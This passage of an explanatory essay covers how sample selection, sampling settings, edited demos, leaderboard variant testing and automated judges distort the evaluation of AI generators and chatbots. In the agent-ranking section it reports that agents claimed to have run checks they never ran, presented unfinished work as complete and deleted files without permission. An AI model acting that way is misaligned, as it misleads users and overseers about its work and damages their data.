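Ramesh and colleagues then compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, an earlier generator, using a majority vote of five raters for each pair of pictures. DALL-E's picture won 90% of the votes on realism and 93% on matching the caption. They don't report reranking DF-GAN's pictures. If a reranker always picked the best picture, the best of nine would beat a single picture from an equally good generator 90% of the time, so we can't tell from the vote how much of DALL-E's lead came from the generator and how much from the reranking. DALL-E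 was also at a disadvantage, because DF-GAN had trained on the dataset that supplied the captions and DALL-E had not.

A user would get the same quality only from a service that made 512 pictures for every request. Far fewer pictures may give most of the benefit, though, since Ramesh and colleagues saw diminishing returns after 32 candidates on automatic measures of picture quality.

Choosing from as few as three samples can change which model looks better. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), the image generator SD-XL followed prompts less well than DALL-E 3, but when an automatic scorer picked SD-XL images from sets of three, the selected images could outperform DALL-E 3's.

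*What You See is What You Read?* (2023) gives human quality scores for images that two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion made from two sets of prompts, DrawBench and COCO. The scores cover both randomly chosen images and images that three different programs picked as the best match for the prompt.

| Prompts and version | Random image | Picked by CLIP | Picked by PaLI | Picked by VQ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
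| DrawBench, version 1.4 | 66.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| DrawBench, version 2.1 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| COCO, version 1.4 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| COCO, version 2.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 87.3 |

On DrawBench, version 1.4 led by 7.7 points with random images. If only version 2.1's images were reranked, it would lead by 11 to 20 points. When both versions' images were reranked, the winner depended on which model chose them. Version 2.1 led with PaLI, version 1.4 led with VQ², and the two were almost level with CLIP. On COCO, version 2.1 led with random images, but version 1.4 led when PaLI chose them. The table has no margins of error, so chance may explain the smaller gaps. Still, a report that mentioned only "the best image per prompt" would omit which model chose the images, even though that choice determined which version led.

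### Sampling settings

Some settings discard unusual outputs before anyone sees them. An image GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and numbers far from zero tend to produce strange pictures. The truncation trick redraws those numbers or moves them closer to zero. The pictures look cleaner but vary less, and raters who see one picture at a time can't notice the lost variety.

Truncation can have a large effect on a score. In the HYPE tests, the same face generator scored 27.6% with truncation and 19.0% without it. Neither setting is dishonest, but when a developer compares a truncated system with an untruncated rival, truncation can account for part of the difference in their scores.

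Text generators have similar controls. OpenAI's GPT-2 samples used top-k truncation, which lets the model draw the next word only from the $k$ most probable ones. Top-p instead keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p, which drops any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. They reported better quality and diversity, and their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

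Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data behind the min-p paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Raters had scored texts from min-p, top-p and basic sampling, which drops no words. The min-p paper left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the total, without mentioning them. Nguyen and colleagues added them to a table after Schaeffer and colleagues raised the problem.

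The paper had also claimed that min-p scored "consistently" higher than top-p across all settings. The evidence was a single statistical test on pooled data, which included a setting that restricted top-p so severely that its scores fell. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded that setting, as Nguyen and colleagues had advised, and tested the rest of the data separately. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after a correction for the number of tests. Chance would typically produce 0.6 significant results, so min-p may help in some settings, but the data don't support the claim that it scores consistently higher.

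Similar choices affected a second experiment, in which a language model judged the outputs. Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. They had two win rates each for min-p and top-p, and published the higher one for min-p (52.01%, not 50.14%) and the lower one for top-p (50.07%, not 50.43%). That gave min-p a lead of 1.94 points. Publishing the other two rates would have put top-p ahead by 0.29 points.

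Trying more settings has the same effect as trying more seeds, because the best of many noisy results is likely to be partly luck. Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for this on a school mathematics test by comparing each method's best result from the same number of randomly chosen settings. Min-p then had no consistent advantage. This test can't show which method writes better stories, but the correction would also work for story writing.

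### A competitor's published examples

Selection is hardest to correct for when a competitor chose the samples. In 2024, researchers at Meta compared their video generator with OpenAI's Sora, which they couldn't use, by taking clips from OpenAI's website. They assumed that OpenAI had picked its best clips, so for each prompt they picked one of five clips from their own model. According to *Movie Gen* (2024), raters preferred Meta's clips by a net 8 percentage points (wins minus losses), with a standard deviation of 5.

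The result depends on a number that only OpenAI knew. If the two systems were equally good and both companies picked perfectly, Meta's best of five would be expected to show the following net lead:

| OpenAI's clip is the best of | Expected net lead for Meta |
|---|---|
| 1 | +67 points |
| 2 | +43 points |
| 4 | +11 points |
| 5 | 0 points |
| 10 | −33 points |

A net lead of 8 points is therefore compatible with Meta's system being better, equal or worse. Meta's comparisons with three rivals it had access to are much easier to interpret, because they used unselected clips from both systems. In overall quality, Meta's system led Runway Gen3 by 35 points and LumaLabs by 61, and was about level with Kling 1.5.

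The prompts came from OpenAI too, which presumably published ones on which Sora had done well. A rival might match Sora on ordinary requests and still look worse on these. *Vidu* (2024), a paper on another video generator, also uses Sora's example prompts and describes the two systems as comparable to some extent.

### Edited demonstrations

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seems to hold a live spoken conversation about what a presenter is doing. Google later confirmed that it had given the model still frames and typed prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

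| What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|
| Gemini identifies a toy duck's material after the presenter squeezes it | A still picture and a typed message that the duck squeaks |
| Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | The ball's starting position, pictures of the swaps and worked examples |
| Gemini invents a geography game | The rules of the game, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

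Google published most of these details on the same day. In the blog post *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) gave many of the prompts and admitted that Gemini doesn't always solve the cup puzzle, but gave no success rate. Most viewers probably never read the post. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and that a notice about reduced delays and shortened answers was in the description, below the "more" button. Viewers couldn't tell from either notice that the model hadn't seen the video or heard the voice.

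Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening, as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Gemini did produce the answers, but viewers judged them as replies in a live conversation, a much harder task than the one Gemini had performed. After an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video so it would appear only beside the explanation. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

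The Toronto company Shy Kids made the short film *Air Head* by selecting and editing footage generated with an early version of Sora. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used, though he added, "My math is bad."

His other figures suggest a lower ratio. He recalled hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each, for a film with about 90 seconds of footage. Three hundred clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of 50 to 1. A ratio of 300 to 1 would take about 1,800 clips. Each clip took about 15 minutes to render, so rendering that many one after another would have taken about 19 days, longer than the whole project.

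The team also edited the clips it kept. It recoloured the balloon, removed faces and strings that Sora had added, sped up clips that came out in slow motion, and sharpened everything with other software. OpenAI said on its website that the artists had edited their videos and were free to modify Sora's output, but viewers can't learn from that notice how much work a similar film would take. Film-makers discard plenty of ordinary footage too, so a high ratio is no criticism of the film, but it matters to someone who watches *Air Head* and expects to get such a shot from one prompt.

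*How we used generative media at I/O 2025*, Google's account of its developer conference, shows a raw clip from its video generator Veo 2 beside the version shown on stage. Such a pair lets viewers see what the editors added, but they would still need to know how many clips the editors rejected.

### What the remedies still let through

Stating the number of tries is easy and lets readers calculate how selective the examples are. The number has to include tries with discarded prompts and settings as well as repeated tries on the final prompt, and outsiders usually can't check it.

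Researchers can also describe how they drew their sample. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, the reporting form mentioned earlier, has a question about this, which *QFrBLiMP* (2025) reproduces. The answer options distinguish random selection by a script from selection by hand, and taking every tenth output doesn't count as random. But researchers can truthfully report a random sample even if somebody had already filtered the collection it came from.

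Many image papers print a grid of uncurated samples, which gives readers a fairer idea of typical quality than one chosen picture. But if one picture in ten is bad, a grid of 16 has a 19% chance of containing no bad ones. A developer who makes ten grids has an 87% chance of finding at least one clean grid to publish, and can still call its pictures "uncurated" because none was chosen individually. Showing the output of the first few seeds in numerical order makes this harder, though the developer can still adjust the settings until those seeds look good.

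Using a fixed set of prompts and generating only one output for each prevents most cherry-picking. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) compared video generators by running each one once on the same 100 prompts, at its default settings. The results of such a test still depend on who wrote the prompts, and developers can tune their systems to a list once it is public. Default settings also differ in ways that raters can see, such as clip length and resolution. Giving every system the same random seed would not make the test fairer, because the same seed produces unrelated pictures in different models.

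Publishing every output lets outsiders compare the samples a developer chose to show with the rest. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) shows selected clips, but its researchers released all their prompts and videos. Meta released unselected Movie Gen videos for its benchmark of 1,003 prompts, and OpenAI released about 250,000 GPT-2 texts for each model size and setting, with and without truncation. Somebody still has to look through the outputs, and outsiders can't tell from them which settings the developer tried and abandoned.

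An independent tester can write new prompts, keep them secret and draw the outputs at random, so that the developer doesn't control the sample. The developer may still choose which version of the model to submit, or give the tester's account more computing power than ordinary customers get. A tester can avoid the second problem by buying an ordinary subscription under another name.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan, including the prompts, the number of tries, the settings for each system and the statistical test, before collecting the data. A plan for the min-p study that named all three sampling methods would have made it hard to overlook that one was missing. But a researcher can still run private trials first and register only the comparison that worked, or register prompts that suit one system. Preregistration helps only if somebody compares the finished paper with the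 plan.

Buyers can run a small check by writing 20 prompts from their real work, running each once and keeping every result. If none of the 20 fails, the true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 14%. This limit is loose, but it describes first-try results, which a gallery of chosen examples can't do, however large it is.

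## How can selection tilt a public voting leaderboard?

Developers can choose which model to enter on a public voting site. A company may test dozens of variants, versions of one model that differ in their final training, and publish only the highest score. It can't show raters the best of ten answers, because visitors write the questions and see one answer from each model.

The best-known voting site is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its votes were the main data for Lee's study of how many judgments a comparison needs and for Chen and colleagues' study of increasingly picky voters.

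### How Arena works

On Arena, a visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or calls it a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site counts only votes cast before the names appear and turns them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.

Public voting solves two problems of small paid panels. First, small panels collect too few votes. LMArena reported more than two million votes a month in September 2025, and two million would cost $180,000 at the nine cents a vote assumed earlier for pairs of speech clips. Second, a developer running its own test can choose prompts that suit its model. On Arena, the developer doesn't control the prompts, and new ones arrive every day.

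Nobody screens the voters, and they may not resemble a product's users. Bloomberg's report on a competing site, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), describes visitors to other platforms as mostly tech enthusiasts. Their questions reflect their interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collection of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents.

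Voters don't have to check facts, and the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most factual errors even when asked to look for them. An Arena rating therefore measures what Arena's voters like, and a developer who learns their tastes can train a model to suit them.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about two million "battles", Arena's term for its comparisons. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing under code names. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

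"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private model variants being tested on Arena from January to March 2025. It found 27 from Meta in March alone, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the three months. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The paper found none from university laboratories. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

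Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 independent votes would give. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high by luck alone. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the best of 27 clips, but here the developer is picking the luckiest measurement.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the difference is probably noise, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

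LMArena also argued that the benefit is small and temporary, because new votes keep arriving after a model's release. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points, so the estimate is plausible. How quickly the gain from luck shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it adds 1,200 new votes to the 1,200 used to pick the winner, 10 of the 20 points gained by luck remain. After 3,600 new votes, 5 remain.

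In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy in force in late 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers more models. It marks the score of every model tested privately before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but it doesn't specify how many.

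Fresh votes remove only the luck. Real variants differ, and some suit voters better than others. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each measurement has a standard error of $e$, then the best of 27 measured ratings will be about $2\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}$ above the average. A share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + e^2)$ of that lead is real, in the sense that voters do prefer the variant. With a standard error of 10 points:

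| True spread between variants | Measured lead of the best of 27 | Part that fresh votes remove | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 40 points | 82 | 5 | 78 |

The size of the advantage therefore depends mostly on how much the variants differ, which outsiders don't know. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which would require spreads of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena called the simulation's spread arbitrary, and it is right that the simulation can't show how much Meta gained.

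A second experiment gives better evidence that variants can differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance only about 3% of the time.

LMArena sees nothing wrong with the part of the gain that remains. It says that any substantial boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds if Arena's visitors want the same things as the developer's customers, and if rival developers have the same opportunity to test.

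LMArena says that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as its system could handle. It also says that it tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few developers knew about the practice. Cohere had entered no private variants before their research, and its staff learned that others did so only when they asked LMArena in November 2024 why their model appeared so rarely. LMArena's policy now states plainly that developers may test multiple variants.

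Singh and colleagues asked for a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and they receive its results privately.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, advertised "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the model they tried didn't seem better than lower-ranked models.

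Meta got its high Arena rating with a Llama 4 variant "optimized for conversationality", but the model it released for free was a different one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result didn't apply to the free model. When journalists asked, Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one.

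LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers, and added the public version of Maverick to the site. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that by 11 April the public version was in 32nd place, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

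Voters did like the experimental variant, so more votes would not have exposed the problem. The mistake was to treat the variant's rating as evidence about a different model.

Arena now requires a developer that wants a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena doesn't explain in its policy how it would detect a difference.

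Even an identical model can behave differently on the site. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. An instruction to be warm and thorough might win votes without any change to the model. The later policy no longer mentions this option.

### Length and formatting

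The Decoder suggests that Meta may have tuned its experimental variant to write detailed, clearly formatted answers. A long answer with headings and bullet points can look thorough at a glance, and visitors who vote for fun have little reason to read closely.

Arena tries to separate this effect from the quality of the content with an adjustment called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

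$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + c\,d)/400}}$$

Here $d$ is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and $c$ is how many rating points such a difference is worth to voters. If there are several features, such as length, headings and lists, each has its own $d$ and $c$. A computer estimates $c$ and the ratings together from all the votes. This works because a model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next, so the votes show whether the same model wins more often when it writes more.

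Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are usually twice as long. If doubling the length is worth an estimated 40 points, based on all the votes, A's lead after adjusting for length is 30 points. A would be expected to win about 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

With style control switched on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, a much smaller drop than the one to 32nd place when the released version replaced it. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the experimental version's success. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their content.

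Style control can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. If voters also enjoy flattery and nobody has measured it, a flattering model keeps that advantage. Style control can also overcorrect. If a longer answer wins because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out, the formula would attribute some of that win to style. The adjusted ranking is most useful as a check on the original one. If a model's rank changes a lot with the adjustment, a buyer should read some of its answers.

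In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. This deals with a weakness that style control can't fix, because a short, plain answer can still be wrong.

People can also rig votes. A study reported in *Fast Company* found that a few hundred rigged votes could distort the rankings (Stokel-Walker, 2025).

### Unequal exposure and unequal data

Arena decides how often each model appears, and it hasn't shown all models equally often. For each developer, Singh and colleagues estimated the largest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models took part in. It was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These estimates are rough. If the battles they collected were spread evenly over the three months, there were only about 65 a day, and the highest of many noisy daily figures will be too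 high, just as the best of 27 ratings is. Still, noise is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between Reka and Google or OpenAI.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors want to use them. Its current policy says that all public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and that it reweights votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct the ratings, but a rarely shown model still has a wider margin of error than one shown often.

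Exposure also gives developers data, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

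Private variants collect prompts too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena has long shared data with developers deliberately. Under its March 2024 policy, LMSYS, which then ran the site, offered developers early access to data from their own models' battles, which it would later release to everyone (LMSYS, 2024). The current policy says that Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them.

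The data could help a developer prepare for the test, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

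| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at answering Arena's questions but did not improve on the knowledge test. LMArena pointed out that a language model had judged the answers on Arena-Hard, so the experiment did not measure how people on the live site would vote. The experiment also did not include a copy of the model trained on similar conversations from elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Arena's data in particular.

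Arena has since published stronger evidence that training on its votes can help a model win more of them. In October 2026, it described a training method for image generators that combines five million votes from its own site with explicit scoring rules. The method lifted the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live image leaderboard. The model's images may also be better for other purposes, but the leaderboard doesn't measure that.

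Finally, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model's rating reflects only the questions people asked before it was retired, and the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose a model is weak in English but excellent in Russian. If Arena retires it early, its rating will stay low, and beating it will have raised other models' ratings by less. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues had requested.

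### Paid by the companies it ranks

When the site's organisers founded a company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". In September 2025, it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its visitors' votes and conversations. By June 2026, sales were running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Constantin notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its value in January at $1.7 billion.

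Many of Arena's customers are companies whose models it ranks, a concern reflected in the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, warns that even the appearance of bias could hurt the business, because Arena depends on people trusting its public rankings. Arena therefore has a strong reason to be fair, but also a reason to keep its largest customers happy.

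When LMArena announced the paid service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", to reserve a sizable part of its battles for public and open models, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. Arena has also published its ranking code and some of its votes. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but they can't check votes Arena hasn't released or count the variants a company tested and dropped.

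Treating votes equally also doesn't remove the advantage of testing more variants. Suppose two equally good developers have variants with a true spread of 20 points, as in the third row of the earlier table. If one tests 27 variants and the other tests three, their chosen models will be about 36 and 15 points above the average variant, even after fresh votes have removed the effect of luck. The first developer would still lead by about 21 points. Publishing the number of variants behind each score would at least let readers know when to suspect this advantage.

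### From votes to finished tasks

Arena now also ranks agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing software or researching a topic. A visitor can't easily compare two agents side by side when each takes dozens of steps, so the site assigns one model at random to each session and records what happens. Random assignment spreads hard and easy tasks evenly across the models, so a difference in average results can be attributed to the model. In one week, visitors gave the agents 160,480 tasks.

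The first version of the ranking, which Arena revised on 18 November 2026, averaged five measures:

| Measure | What Arena counted | Depends on the user's opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Yes |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints | Yes |
| Response to corrections | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix | Yes |
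| Recovery from errors | How many commands the agent needed before one worked again | No |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | No |

These measures are closer to what a buyer cares about than a vote on two chat replies, because the users bring real work. But three of the five still depend on what users notice, and Arena reports that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate index of how well agents follow their users' intentions, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It found that even leading models had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

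A user who believes such a claim may well click "approve", and the ranking would count the task as a success. To find out how often this happens, somebody would have to run the code and open the files from a sample of approved tasks.

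## Can automated judges take over?

An LLM judge is a large language model that replaces a human rater. A developer gives it a request, one or two answers and some instructions, and it returns a grade or picks the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, points out that it allows large benchmarks and quick iteration with little human work. For example, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) collected more than 100,000 scores from 12 models for 2,377 student essays. At five minutes per score, human raters would have needed over 8,000 hours to produce that many.

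### Testing judges against people

Developers often decide whether to trust an automated judge by comparing its scores with human scores for some of the same outputs, as *Metric Match* (2026) describes. If the scores agree well enough, the judge replaces the raters. This is circular, because the raters may agree poorly with each other. A judge can look poor because the raters were careless, as the translation metrics of 2020 did.

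Random errors in the human labels limit how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and a single voter picks it 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with only 80% of the votes. Two voters would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that is right 85% of the time would agree with 71% of the votes, so it would look better than a human rater.

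This calculation assumes that the judge and the voters make independent mistakes. A judge that shared the voters' mistakes, such as overrating long answers, could agree with more than 80% of the votes and score higher than the perfect judge.

Many developers report the share of identical verdicts, a measure that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticise in *Reliability without Validity* because it isn't corrected for chance. In the MT-Bench tests in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), human raters matched the majority vote 83% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which does correct for chance, was only 0.48. The best of three automated judges reached an alpha of 0.43 with the human raters, nearly matching the humans' agreement with each other, which was itself low.

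When automated judges and human voters disagree, it is hard to say who is wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, describe an experiment by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles where each picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Either a bias shared by the judges or careless voting could explain the difference. If voters picked the worse answer 25% of the time and each judge were independently right 85% of the time, all three judges would disagree with the vote on about 16% of battles, even with no shared bias. One vote per battle isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

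### Minorities and experts

An automated judge can match the average rater and still miss something important. Suppose 70% of people find a joke funny and 30% find it offensive. A judge that always answers "funny" agrees with 70% of people, while two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time. The judge would pass the usual test without reporting the offence. Running it again wouldn't help much, because its answers vary with random word choice, which needn't reflect the differences between people.

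*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters on hate speech. The models differed from people in how severely they rated comments and in how much their ratings depended on which group a comment targeted. The researchers warn that standard evaluations would largely hide these differences.

Agreement between human and automated judges can also vary widely depending on the quality being rated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Agreement can therefore be high on average but poor on some aspects.

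Experts may notice unstated requirements that an automated judge overlooks, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a checklist for each request. Automated judges without checklists picked the better answer about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Judges that wrote their own checklists were right about 58% of the time. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the experts' checklists than with checklists written by models. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so judges probably do better on ordinary pairs.

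The choice of human raters therefore affects which judge looks good. Haldar and Hockenmaier also used news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had graded. Agreement between the two groups, measured by alpha, was at most 0.25 on any quality, so no judge could agree closely with both.

### Repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier mainly wanted to know whether automated judges give the same ratings when run again. They ran three freely available models three times each on the same material, with the same prompt and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was true to its article, and another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations. The table gives each judge's alpha across its three runs.

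| Judge | Is the summary true to the article? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on the conversations in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a developer can switch this off. Switching it off made the judges' verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Their accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which was within the typical variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

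Newer judges seem more consistent. In Han and Kim's study, the judges gave the same verdict all three times on 81% to 100% of about 500 battles. These results are only loosely comparable with Qwen3's, because the questions differed and each of Han and Kim's verdicts combined two runs with the answers in opposite order. Neither study is directly comparable with the human repeat scores given earlier, because those people rated other material, usually twice and often weeks apart.

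Consistency also says nothing about accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

### Severity and bias

Sunkavalli had 12 models score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219. Yet each model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have thought the models almost interchangeable. On four sets of English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

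A judge's severity can also change when its developer updates it. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, so a school that switched partway through a year would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students' writing had not worsened.

Severity matters less when a judge compares two answers, but other biases remain. The 2023 study found that most judges favoured the answer they saw first, and that judges could favour long answers over better short ones. Han and Kim showed every pair of answers in both orders, and the verdict changed for 11% to 21% of pairs, depending on the judge. Arena also reports that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

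Such biases may change a ranking. The table shows how well each of Han and Kim's judges matched the votes on individual battles and how many of the 36 pairs of systems it ranked in the same order as the voters did.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with the votes | Pairs in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
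| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

The kappas are low partly because the researchers left out tied votes, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Two judges still ranked the systems almost exactly as voters did, because many of their disagreements cancelled out. Luna agreed with voters on only slightly more than the 18 pairs expected by chance. The smaller Claude model matched the voters better than the two larger ones, which shows that its preferences were closer to theirs, but not that it judged quality better.

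Collecting more verdicts from an automated judge can't correct its bias. Voters showed a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that Han and Kim compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to match the voters' choice reliably in 22 of these pairs, while people needed 50 or more votes in eight. Luna couldn't match the voters' choice reliably in 16 of the 23 pairs with up to 100 verdicts.

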